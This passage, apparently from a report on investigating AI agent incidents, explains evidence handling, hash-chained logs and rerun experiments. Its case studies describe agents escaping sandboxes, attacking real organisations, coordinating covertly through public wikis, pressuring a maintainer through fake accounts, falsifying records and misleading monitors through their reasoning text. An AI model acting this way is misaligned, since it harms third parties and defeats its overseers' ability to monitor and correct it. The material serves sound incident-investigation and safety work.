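| 4 | Working memory of the server and the scaffolding | Investigators can copy it in principle, but tools for interpreting it are immature |
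| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | They usually survive if someone had switched logging on |
| 6 | The document store that the agent searches | It survives, but its contents change |
| 7 | Saved tool calls and the agent's long-term memory | They survive if the scaffolding stores them |
| 8 | The model's weights | They are stable, but usually only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model | They are stable, but usually stay with the original developer |

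The first three items are available only if recording software was running before the incident. Afterwards, an investigator does best to start with the highest item on the list that can still be obtained, even if a lower one would reveal more. For the advice firm, that means copying its logs and document store on the first day and asking the provider for the training data later. The order is only a guide, since a log that is deleted after 24 hours needs copying before a document store that changes once a month.

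### A log that exposes later changes

Investigators need to know whether anyone has altered a record. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a different one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing weights, datasets and logs on collection. Comparing digests later can show whether the evidence has changed since then, but not whether an agent or employee edited a log before it was collected.

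A hash-chained log protects records earlier, from when the software writes each entry. The calculation for each digest includes the previous digest, so a change to one entry affects all later digests. For example, a simple made-up function could add the time as a four-digit number, the number of letters in the entry, and seven times the previous digest, then keep the last three digits of the total. The first entry uses 0 as the previous digest.

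| Entry | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 connection lost | 1405 + 14 + 7 × 0 = 1419 | 419 |
| 14:06 warning live database | 1406 + 19 + 7 × 419 = 4358 | 358 |
| 14:07 tables deleted | 1407 + 13 + 7 × 358 = 3926 | 926 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "connected test database", which has 21 letters. Its digest should now be 360, but the log still has 358, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. A more careful forger would also change the stored digests to 360 for the second entry and 940 for the third. The forged log is then consistent with itself, and a checker can detect the change only by comparing its last digest with a copy of the original last digest, 926, kept where the forger can't reach it.

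The company therefore has to send the latest digest regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. The digest reveals nothing about the entries, so sharing it creates no privacy problem. Entries written since the last handover are unprotected. If the auditor received digest 358 at 14:06 and nothing afterwards, the company could delete the 14:07 entry and still present a valid log ending in 358.

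The made-up function is too weak for real use. Replacing "lost" with "made" would leave the first digest unchanged, because both words have four letters. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has found a practical way to produce two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

With a sound function and an outside copy of the digest, an auditor can detect any change made to the covered entries since the handover. The chain does not show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent controls the logging and writes "connected test database" in the first place, the chain runs from 419 to 360 to 940, and the auditor receives 940 as the genuine digest. The chain does not reveal omissions either. If the software never logs the warning, the deletion directly follows the lost connection and gets the digest 353,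 and the two entries form a valid chain. The agent should therefore have no control over the logging software, and investigators need a second record to compare with the first.

### Comparing records from different parties

Several organisations usually hold traces of the same AI incident, and each kind of record has different gaps.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can establish | What it may miss |
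|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | The developer or the company running the agent | Instructions, reasoning text and commands | What a program did after the agent started it |
| Network log | The company running the agent, or its cloud provider | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent | The content, if the connection was encrypted |
| Billing data | The cloud or model provider | How much computing time or text the account used | What the agent did with it |
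| Server log | The affected organisation | Which requests arrived and what they changed | Who or what was behind them, and why |

Investigators first have to put the records on one clock. They can look for events that two parties recorded, such as a large file transfer, and compare the times. If the server log is consistently two minutes ahead of the network log, they subtract two minutes from the server log's times before putting the events in order. They then match the entries one by one and examine any in either log that have no match.

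For example, an agent's transcript contains 40 requests to a supplier's website, the network log contains 52, and the supplier's server log contains 50. The 12 requests missing from the transcript may come from a script that the agent left running, or from another program on the same machine. The two missing from the server log may have failed before reaching the server. Investigators can also use the provider's bill as a rough check for missing transcripts. If the provider charged for 1.2 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and the transcripts account for 900,000, a quarter of the use is unexplained. Automatic retries may explain some of it, but the investigators should look for missing runs before they draw conclusions about the agent's behaviour.

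Two records can share a mistake. If the same scaffolding code writes both the transcript and the network log, one bug can remove the same request from both. The affected organisation's server log is usually the record most independent of the agent, although that organisation may also have reasons to hide something, such as poor security.

### The German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues from the Nightingale collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an investigation based mainly on records from an affected website, DseWiki. People had edited this 25-year-old German-language wiki about programming only 20 times in the past decade. Agents using more than 3,700 self-chosen names posted about 18,000 messages on it and other sites.

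Most of the agents seem to have been answering timed series of questions that required online research. They were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way to post to a wiki through their read access. A network log that classed their requests as page views would have looked harmless, while the wiki's history recorded new text. The agents began posting links on 24 May. From 16 June, they made about 13,000 edits in a week, exchanging answers and ways around their restrictions. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

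A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but Von Arx and colleagues rebuilt them from the edit history. Some pages are lost for good because the sites did not save very short edits. The threshold was 64 characters on DseWiki and 100 on another site. The agents also tried to preserve pages. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 19 June they noticed the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and began making backups with names starting with ZZZ.

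The agents' own dates could not be used to build a timeline. Names such as OpenAIJul3Watcher and OAIResearchMar26 contain dates that do not match when the edits were made, apparently because each agent had been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen day. The researchers could order the events only because the wiki timestamped each edit using its own clock.

To identify who was running the agents, the investigators compared the wiki's records with information from elsewhere. The agents called themselves OpenAI's, but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, an address that OpenAI publicly lists for ChatGPT's page-reading tool usually visited the same page. This suggests that the agents used OpenAI's models, but an outside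 customer could have been running them. From 21 June, visitors with human-like browsing patterns arrived from 13 addresses that a public registry assigns to OpenAI, and a day later the agents almost stopped. Each of these facts has another possible explanation, but together they made a strong case that OpenAI was running the agents.

The researchers had close to black-box access. They could establish what the agents posted and when, but they could not see the agents' chains of thought, and they present their account of the agents' motives as a best guess. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing, and they inferred from timing that OpenAI probably stopped the agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) was less cautious. It said the setting was probably a test of the agents' hacking abilities, although the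 researchers' report describes a look-up task.

The first report was also incomplete. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing further sites within hours, having given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar traces. Volunteers soon linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity, and Fortune (2026) reported that some of this activity fell outside the period in the original report. An AI agent was useful here because anybody could open and check the public pages it found.

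OpenAI at first said it could not respond to the findings because it had not seen the report before publication. It disputed an outside expert's claim that the tampering with the site was attempted hacking, and said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*. On 5 September, a day after the report appeared, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). This confirmed the researchers' most important inference, which they had made without OpenAI's internal records.

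After the acknowledgement, OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had not spoken earlier, CTech noted. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the company had known for weeks, but visits from its addresses suggest that some employees saw the pages on 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the report. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, along with six new cases (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* did not list the wiki among the six. As of 18 September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the number of messages, the purpose of the task, or whether its staff had shut the agents down.

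OpenAI's transcripts and internal messages could probably settle these points, if the company still has them. Under a 30-day retention limit, such as Anthropic's default in 2025, transcripts from 22 June would have expired on 22 July, about a month before the researchers found the first traces in late August. OpenAI has said it reviewed petabytes of agent logs, so it may well have kept the relevant ones, but outsiders cannot check that from a wiki.

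## How can a proposed cause be tested by experiment?

Even a complete and unaltered log records only one course of events, so two explanations that call for different repairs can both fit it. To choose between them, investigators have to change something and see whether the failure returns.

### Two causes that fit the same log

In the example of the deleted customer database, suppose the engineer has two explanations before rerunning anything. Explanation A is that the wrong address in the configuration file caused the deletion. Explanation B is that the agent tends to work around whatever blocks it and would have reached the live database anyway. Based on experience with bad configuration files, the engineer gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The log contains a lost connection, a reconnection, a warning and a deletion. Although these events fit A well, they are just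 as likely under B, so the log doesn't change the probabilities.

The engineer then corrects the address and reruns the agent. This change has a 0.9 probability of preventing the deletion if A is right, but only 0.2 if B is right. The agent deletes the tables again. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of that result if the cause is right, then divides by the sum of these products.

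| | A: wrong address | B: agent works around obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the deletion happens again | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Probability after the test | 0.07 / 0.31 = 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77 |

If the deletion had not happened again, the probability of A would have risen to about 0.91. A single rerun can shift the probabilities this far because the engineer expects a different result under each explanation. Taking away all the agent's permissions would be a good safeguard, but it would prevent the deletion under either explanation, so it would not help the engineer choose between them.

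The inputs are judgements, and the formula divides the whole probability between A and B even if the true cause is something nobody thought of. In the ten corrected runs described earlier, the agent deleted the tables six times. That result reduces the probability of A to under 1%, but B would lead us to expect about eight deletions, so the file may still have contributed.

### How the tests work

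The simplest test is a replay. The engineer gives the same model version the same inputs, settings and tool results as in the incident, and checks whether it takes the same steps. Ordinary software usually does, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so one replay that turns out differently means little. Replays are mainly useful for checking that the copy of the system matches the original. If the test server returns an error that the original server never returned, the results of later experiments on it will be hard to interpret.

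For resampling, the engineer first looks for the decision point, the last moment at which the agent could easily have done something else. In the database case, this is just after the warning at 14:06. The engineer cuts the transcript there, restores the server to its state at that minute, runs the agent many times and counts the deletions. If the cut is too late, the agent has already committed itself and the failure looks inevitable. Cutting too early makes each run long and expensive, and many runs will never reach the situation in question.

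A counterfactual test repeats the runs with one thing changed. It also needs a control with a harmless change, because any edit to a transcript may affect the model's behaviour. If the engineer adds a line to the configuration file to correct the address, another set of runs should instead have an equally long line that changes nothing.

If investigators suspect that a model learned the behaviour in training, they can remove the suspected data and train again. Retraining a large model from the beginning is usually too expensive, so a developer is more likely to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continue training from it twice, once with the suspected data and once without. Adding the suspected data to see whether the behaviour appears is easier, but it shows only that such data can cause the behaviour, not that it did in this case.

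An investigator without access to the model can still test an explanation against evidence that nobody has examined yet. Before opening the agent's other transcripts, the engineer writes down what each explanation implies, because almost any explanation can be adjusted to fit records that its author has already read. If B is right, the agent should also have looked for passwords on other occasions when a system refused it access, whereas if A is right, it should not have.

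### How many runs are enough

An agent that fails only some of the time can pass a test by luck. If it fails in 10% of runs, the chance that it passes ten runs in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An engineer who corrected the file, saw ten clean runs and declared the problem solved could easily be wrong. The engineer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure.

| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
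|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can show. If 100 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 100 runs roughly one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If a company runs the agent 10,000 times a month, a 3% rate means about 300 failures a month.

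Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If a repair halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the engineer needs about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. These figures also assume the runs are independent. If they all use the same flawed copy of a server, more runs will not correct the error.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

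Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published a diagnosis of its own incidents, tested it by experiment and revised it. The work began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The review found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

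All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. Anthropic set no limits in the prompt on where Claude could look for the flag.

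In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its fictional target and attacked a real company with a similar name. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

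Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the scaffolding and test environment around a model, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. In Anthropic's view, it had given the models false information and they had acted on it, "arguably reasonably". The company still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped unprompted, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

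The diagnosis depended on what the models had believed, and the main evidence for those beliefs was their reasoning text. Anthropic had not yet tested whether the stated belief affected what the models did.

### The batch that the search missed

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR. The runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, although the July post had dated the earliest incident to April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Irregular had built the environment for that incident too.

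An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the setup prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It then found a way onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This process found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but it does not show how many unknown cases the search would miss. Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

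The fourth incident also gave Anthropic an unplanned way to check the July diagnosis against evidence it had not yet examined. If the models attacked because they falsely believed they were in a simulation, that belief should have appeared in this incident too. But none of the model's reasoning passages described the environment as simulated, although 87% treated the machines as part of the exercise and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. A broader version of the diagnosis, that the models mistook real systems for legitimate targets, still fits all four incidents.

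### What the reruns changed

By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One was motivated reasoning, which it later called biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In its full reassessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

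The experiments on Mythos 5 tested the July diagnosis that the model attacked because it thought the internet was fake. If that was right, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. The researchers resampled from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, and edited the preceding output to include realistic details such as genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

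When the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The July diagnosis was therefore partly right, since what the model took to be real did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

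The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly done so in only three cases during the incident, about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies whether each output was real or simulated, and nobody had asked the original. Still, the original called the outputs part of the simulation in 72% of cases, so it had not merely ignored the question.

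Another experiment suggested a cause that Anthropic had not proposed in July. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the named hosts and accounts were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started it. A company that had read only the transcript might have added a scope reminder at the start of the task and expected it to keep working for the next 1,800 actions.

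Resampling undermined the July report's most encouraging finding, that the internal research model backed off after recognising a real company. The researchers reran the model from the point of recognition, for up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, so its behaviour in the actual incident was probably unusual. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each moment may still stop eventually. About half of all runs would end within 130 actions if successive stretches of ten actions were independent. Anthropic does not know whether they are, and if they are not, the model might continue indefinitely.

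The researchers then changed one thing at a time for this model and for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Change | Result in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | The company's details looked invented | Backed off in 0% |
| Internal research model | Neutral statement added to its reasoning | Backed off in 14% |
| Internal research model | Statement that the target is real added to its reasoning | Backed off in 100% |
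| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real company's site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing a long-established business | Engaged in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner stating that access is not permitted | Engaged in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | Engaged in 0% |

The neutral statement is the control. It raised the rate at which the internal model backed off from 5.5% to 14%, so the 100% rate with the statement about a real target should be compared with 14%. Evidence that the company was real changed almost nothing for Opus 4.7, because the model already treated the company as real and the attack as permitted. Both models had attacked real companies during the same kind of exercise, but a warning that the target was real would have helped only with the internal model. For Opus 4.7, a warning that it lacked permission would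 have helped.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, including one that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

### The model or the environment

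All four incidents happened in environments built by one outside company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded from this that the problem was the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed.

To test whether the model also mattered, investigators can keep the situation the same and swap the model. Anthropic ran nine models for a single turn from the moment when Mythos 5 had committed to the upload. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in all of them. The choice of model therefore made a large difference with the same open connection and false prompt. However, no model was safest in every situation. Opus 5 almost never held back from a similar point in the internal model's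 transcript.

Testing a model on a single turn from the middle of another model's transcript is artificial, so Anthropic also built full reenactments in which a model started from the beginning. In one, the model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

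These rates support the idea that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such behaviour, but they do not predict how often it would happen in real use. Another AI system, the "auditor", ran the scenario and tried to bring out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

The ranking of models is also uncertain. In a separate reenactment, the task required a model to leave its sandbox. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its figures are 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

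### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic suspected that flawed training had contributed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. To test whether this could lead to attacks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. Anthropic reported that in simulations this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems.

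In a simplified reenactment of the attack on Hugging Face, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained in this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which had a different mix of training environments and did not attack in the reenactment.

A second experiment came closer to the removal test. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included some early "alignment environments". In some of these, for example, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without these environments because employees found it more usable. The released version's rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so comparing the two versions could not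 isolate the effect of the alignment environments.

After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the original run, using a larger set of alignment environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

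This suggests a remedy, but it does not identify what originally caused the biased reasoning. If training had rewarded it directly, it should have become more common as training went on, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late. Anthropic concluded that it could not find a single root cause, whereas an automated postmortem with a mandatory "Root Cause" field would have required one.

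### Reasoning text that misled a monitor

Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the incidents. One was an offline monitor that uses Opus 4.8 to read transcripts afterwards and flag sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, probably too few for anyone to have noticed the incident. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

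This counterfactual test of the monitor isolates the cause well because the actions were the same in both cases. The difference came from the text in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. That text had led the monitor to the same conclusion that Anthropic's staff had reached in July. An analysis agent that reconstructs an incident from the full transcript could be misled in the same way, even if it is unconnected to the agent that failed.

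Investigators could run the analysis twice, with and without the chain of thought, and have a person examine any incident where the results differ. Hiding the reasoning text from every monitor would not solve the problem. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor reacted only to passages in which the model acknowledged the harm and flagged none of its tool calls, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch all of these behaviours reliably.

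### A second incident, tested by two organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, during a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed (AISI, 2026).

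AISI and Anthropic each investigated the incident and published their findings on 23 October. AISI states that Anthropic did its analysis independently, although some of the press called the work a joint review. The two used different experiments. Anthropic reran the model from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

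AISI built simulated copies of the whole evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these copies the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. The model also attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

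According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI also told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. In the PyPI incident, by contrast, one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. The situations were different, and AISI's copies were simulated, so the model may not have believed the statement. Until someone tests both edits in both settings, an operator should not count on a plain warning to stop this model.

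The two organisations had different interests in the outcome. AISI had left the internet open, so a finding against the model takes some attention off that decision. Anthropic had built the model, which makes its finding against Mythos 5 more persuasive. Both had access to the model, so each could do more than read the other's account.

### Anthropic as its own investigator

For its own four incidents, Anthropic chose the transcripts, designed the experiments and decided what to publish. Claude models reviewed the flagged transcripts, simulated outside systems in reruns and graded the results. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff could not check every grade by hand and advises more caution about absolute rates than about comparisons between conditions. A grader that is too strict by the same amount in every condition would distort Opus 4.7's rates of 69% and 23% but leave most of the gap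 between them.

The company's revised account is more critical of its models than the first, which counts in its favour. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript. But an organisation that investigates itself can leave out a test without anyone noticing, and some of the company's conclusions are still convenient for it, such as the view that current training methods can probably fix these particular faults.

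METR is to provide the outside check. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended. To repeat the reruns, METR would also need sampling access to the models. Anthropic mentioned this access in July, but the September description of the agreement does not specifically list it.

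METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four hacking incidents by 5 November, so the revised diagnosis still depends on Anthropic's own experiments. METR did publish a report about Anthropic that day, but it examined how AI is speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the report is separate from METR's work on the incidents.

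### When a rerun is impossible or misleading

Investigators cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn or restricted. Anyone can read the published Mythos 5 transcript, but Kumari reported that only selected partners could use the model. A successor is a poor substitute because it may behave differently. Mythos 5.1 refrained from the upload far more often than Mythos 5, so an outsider who tested the newer model would have concluded that the incident was unlikely. To keep reruns possible, a developer would have to store each model version for as long as someone might need to investigate it.

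A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because the results could err in either direction. Mythos 5 did more harm when it took its surroundings to be fake, so reenactments may overstate the danger. A model that suspects it is being examined may instead behave better than usual. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement could therefore be a response to the test, and Anthropic says that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

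Sometimes the environment in which the incident happened no longer exists. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and nobody could responsibly upload it again to see which companies' scanners would install it. Anthropic had a Claude model simulate the real systems' replies, but these may have contained clues that they were artificial. Resampling from the middle of a transcript avoids some of these problems, but it keeps the earlier misconduct in the model's context. If momentum is a real effect, that alone makes further misconduct more likely.

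Most organisations could avoid part of this problem by copying the affected servers before repairing them. Copying them delays the return to service, and the engineers under pressure to restore it are often the ones who must later explain the failure.

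## What did outside investigators learn from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were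 involved, and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July. OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed what the agents did and why. The investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. Their investigation is therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn from an incident's records when they cannot experiment on the model that caused it.

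### What the investigators and OpenAI agreed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all. On 29 July, they and OpenAI settled on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them never meant for release?
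- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six resemble questions that METR proposed in an earlier article on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's article: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore establish what happened, in what order, and what reasons the agents gave, but they had little scope to look for a root cause.

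METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' one safeguard was a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had made any undisclosed cuts that mattered to their conclusions. According to the published statement, it had not. This gives readers more information than a report with undisclosed cuts and no such statement would, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what mattered.

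The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, which are relevant to why the agents behaved as they did.

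### How more data changed the account

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a broader search, for about 1,300 in all | The order of events in the large group projects, and the falsification of some records |

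The investigators also had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It arrived late on the last day of the first visit, so they had almost no time to use it before writing their first draft.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Although sensible for finding an attack, this method was poorly suited to finding out what led to it. The attack grew out of other group projects on the message board, and many transcripts documenting those projects would not be expected to match the search.

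To measure how much they were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched in more detail and matched six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. A report published at that point would have based its account of the attack mainly on what a minority of the attackers did.

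For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The investigators could judge what the search would miss because its rule was simple and did not depend on suspicious behaviour.

The new transcripts showed that the investigators had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages. They had taken it for a stage of one of the group projects, but it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name. The later agent became one of the main organisers and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen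 agents had received work that originated with it. Reading the name as a project stage would have hidden how much of the work came from this one agent.

On this evidence, the first draft was of little use as a finished account, but it helped identify what to ask for next. Wijk and colleagues had told OpenAI on 3 August that they would proceed with the existing data if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI at first accepted this because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It reversed that decision only after the sampling test had measured the gap.

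### Checking for missing transcripts

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the sampling test with a fresh set of 100 messages. An analysis agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each message. It found the action for 93 messages, and for six more it found the probable author but not the action. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. (The breakdown in the report adds up to 101 messages, a small slip that does not change the result.)

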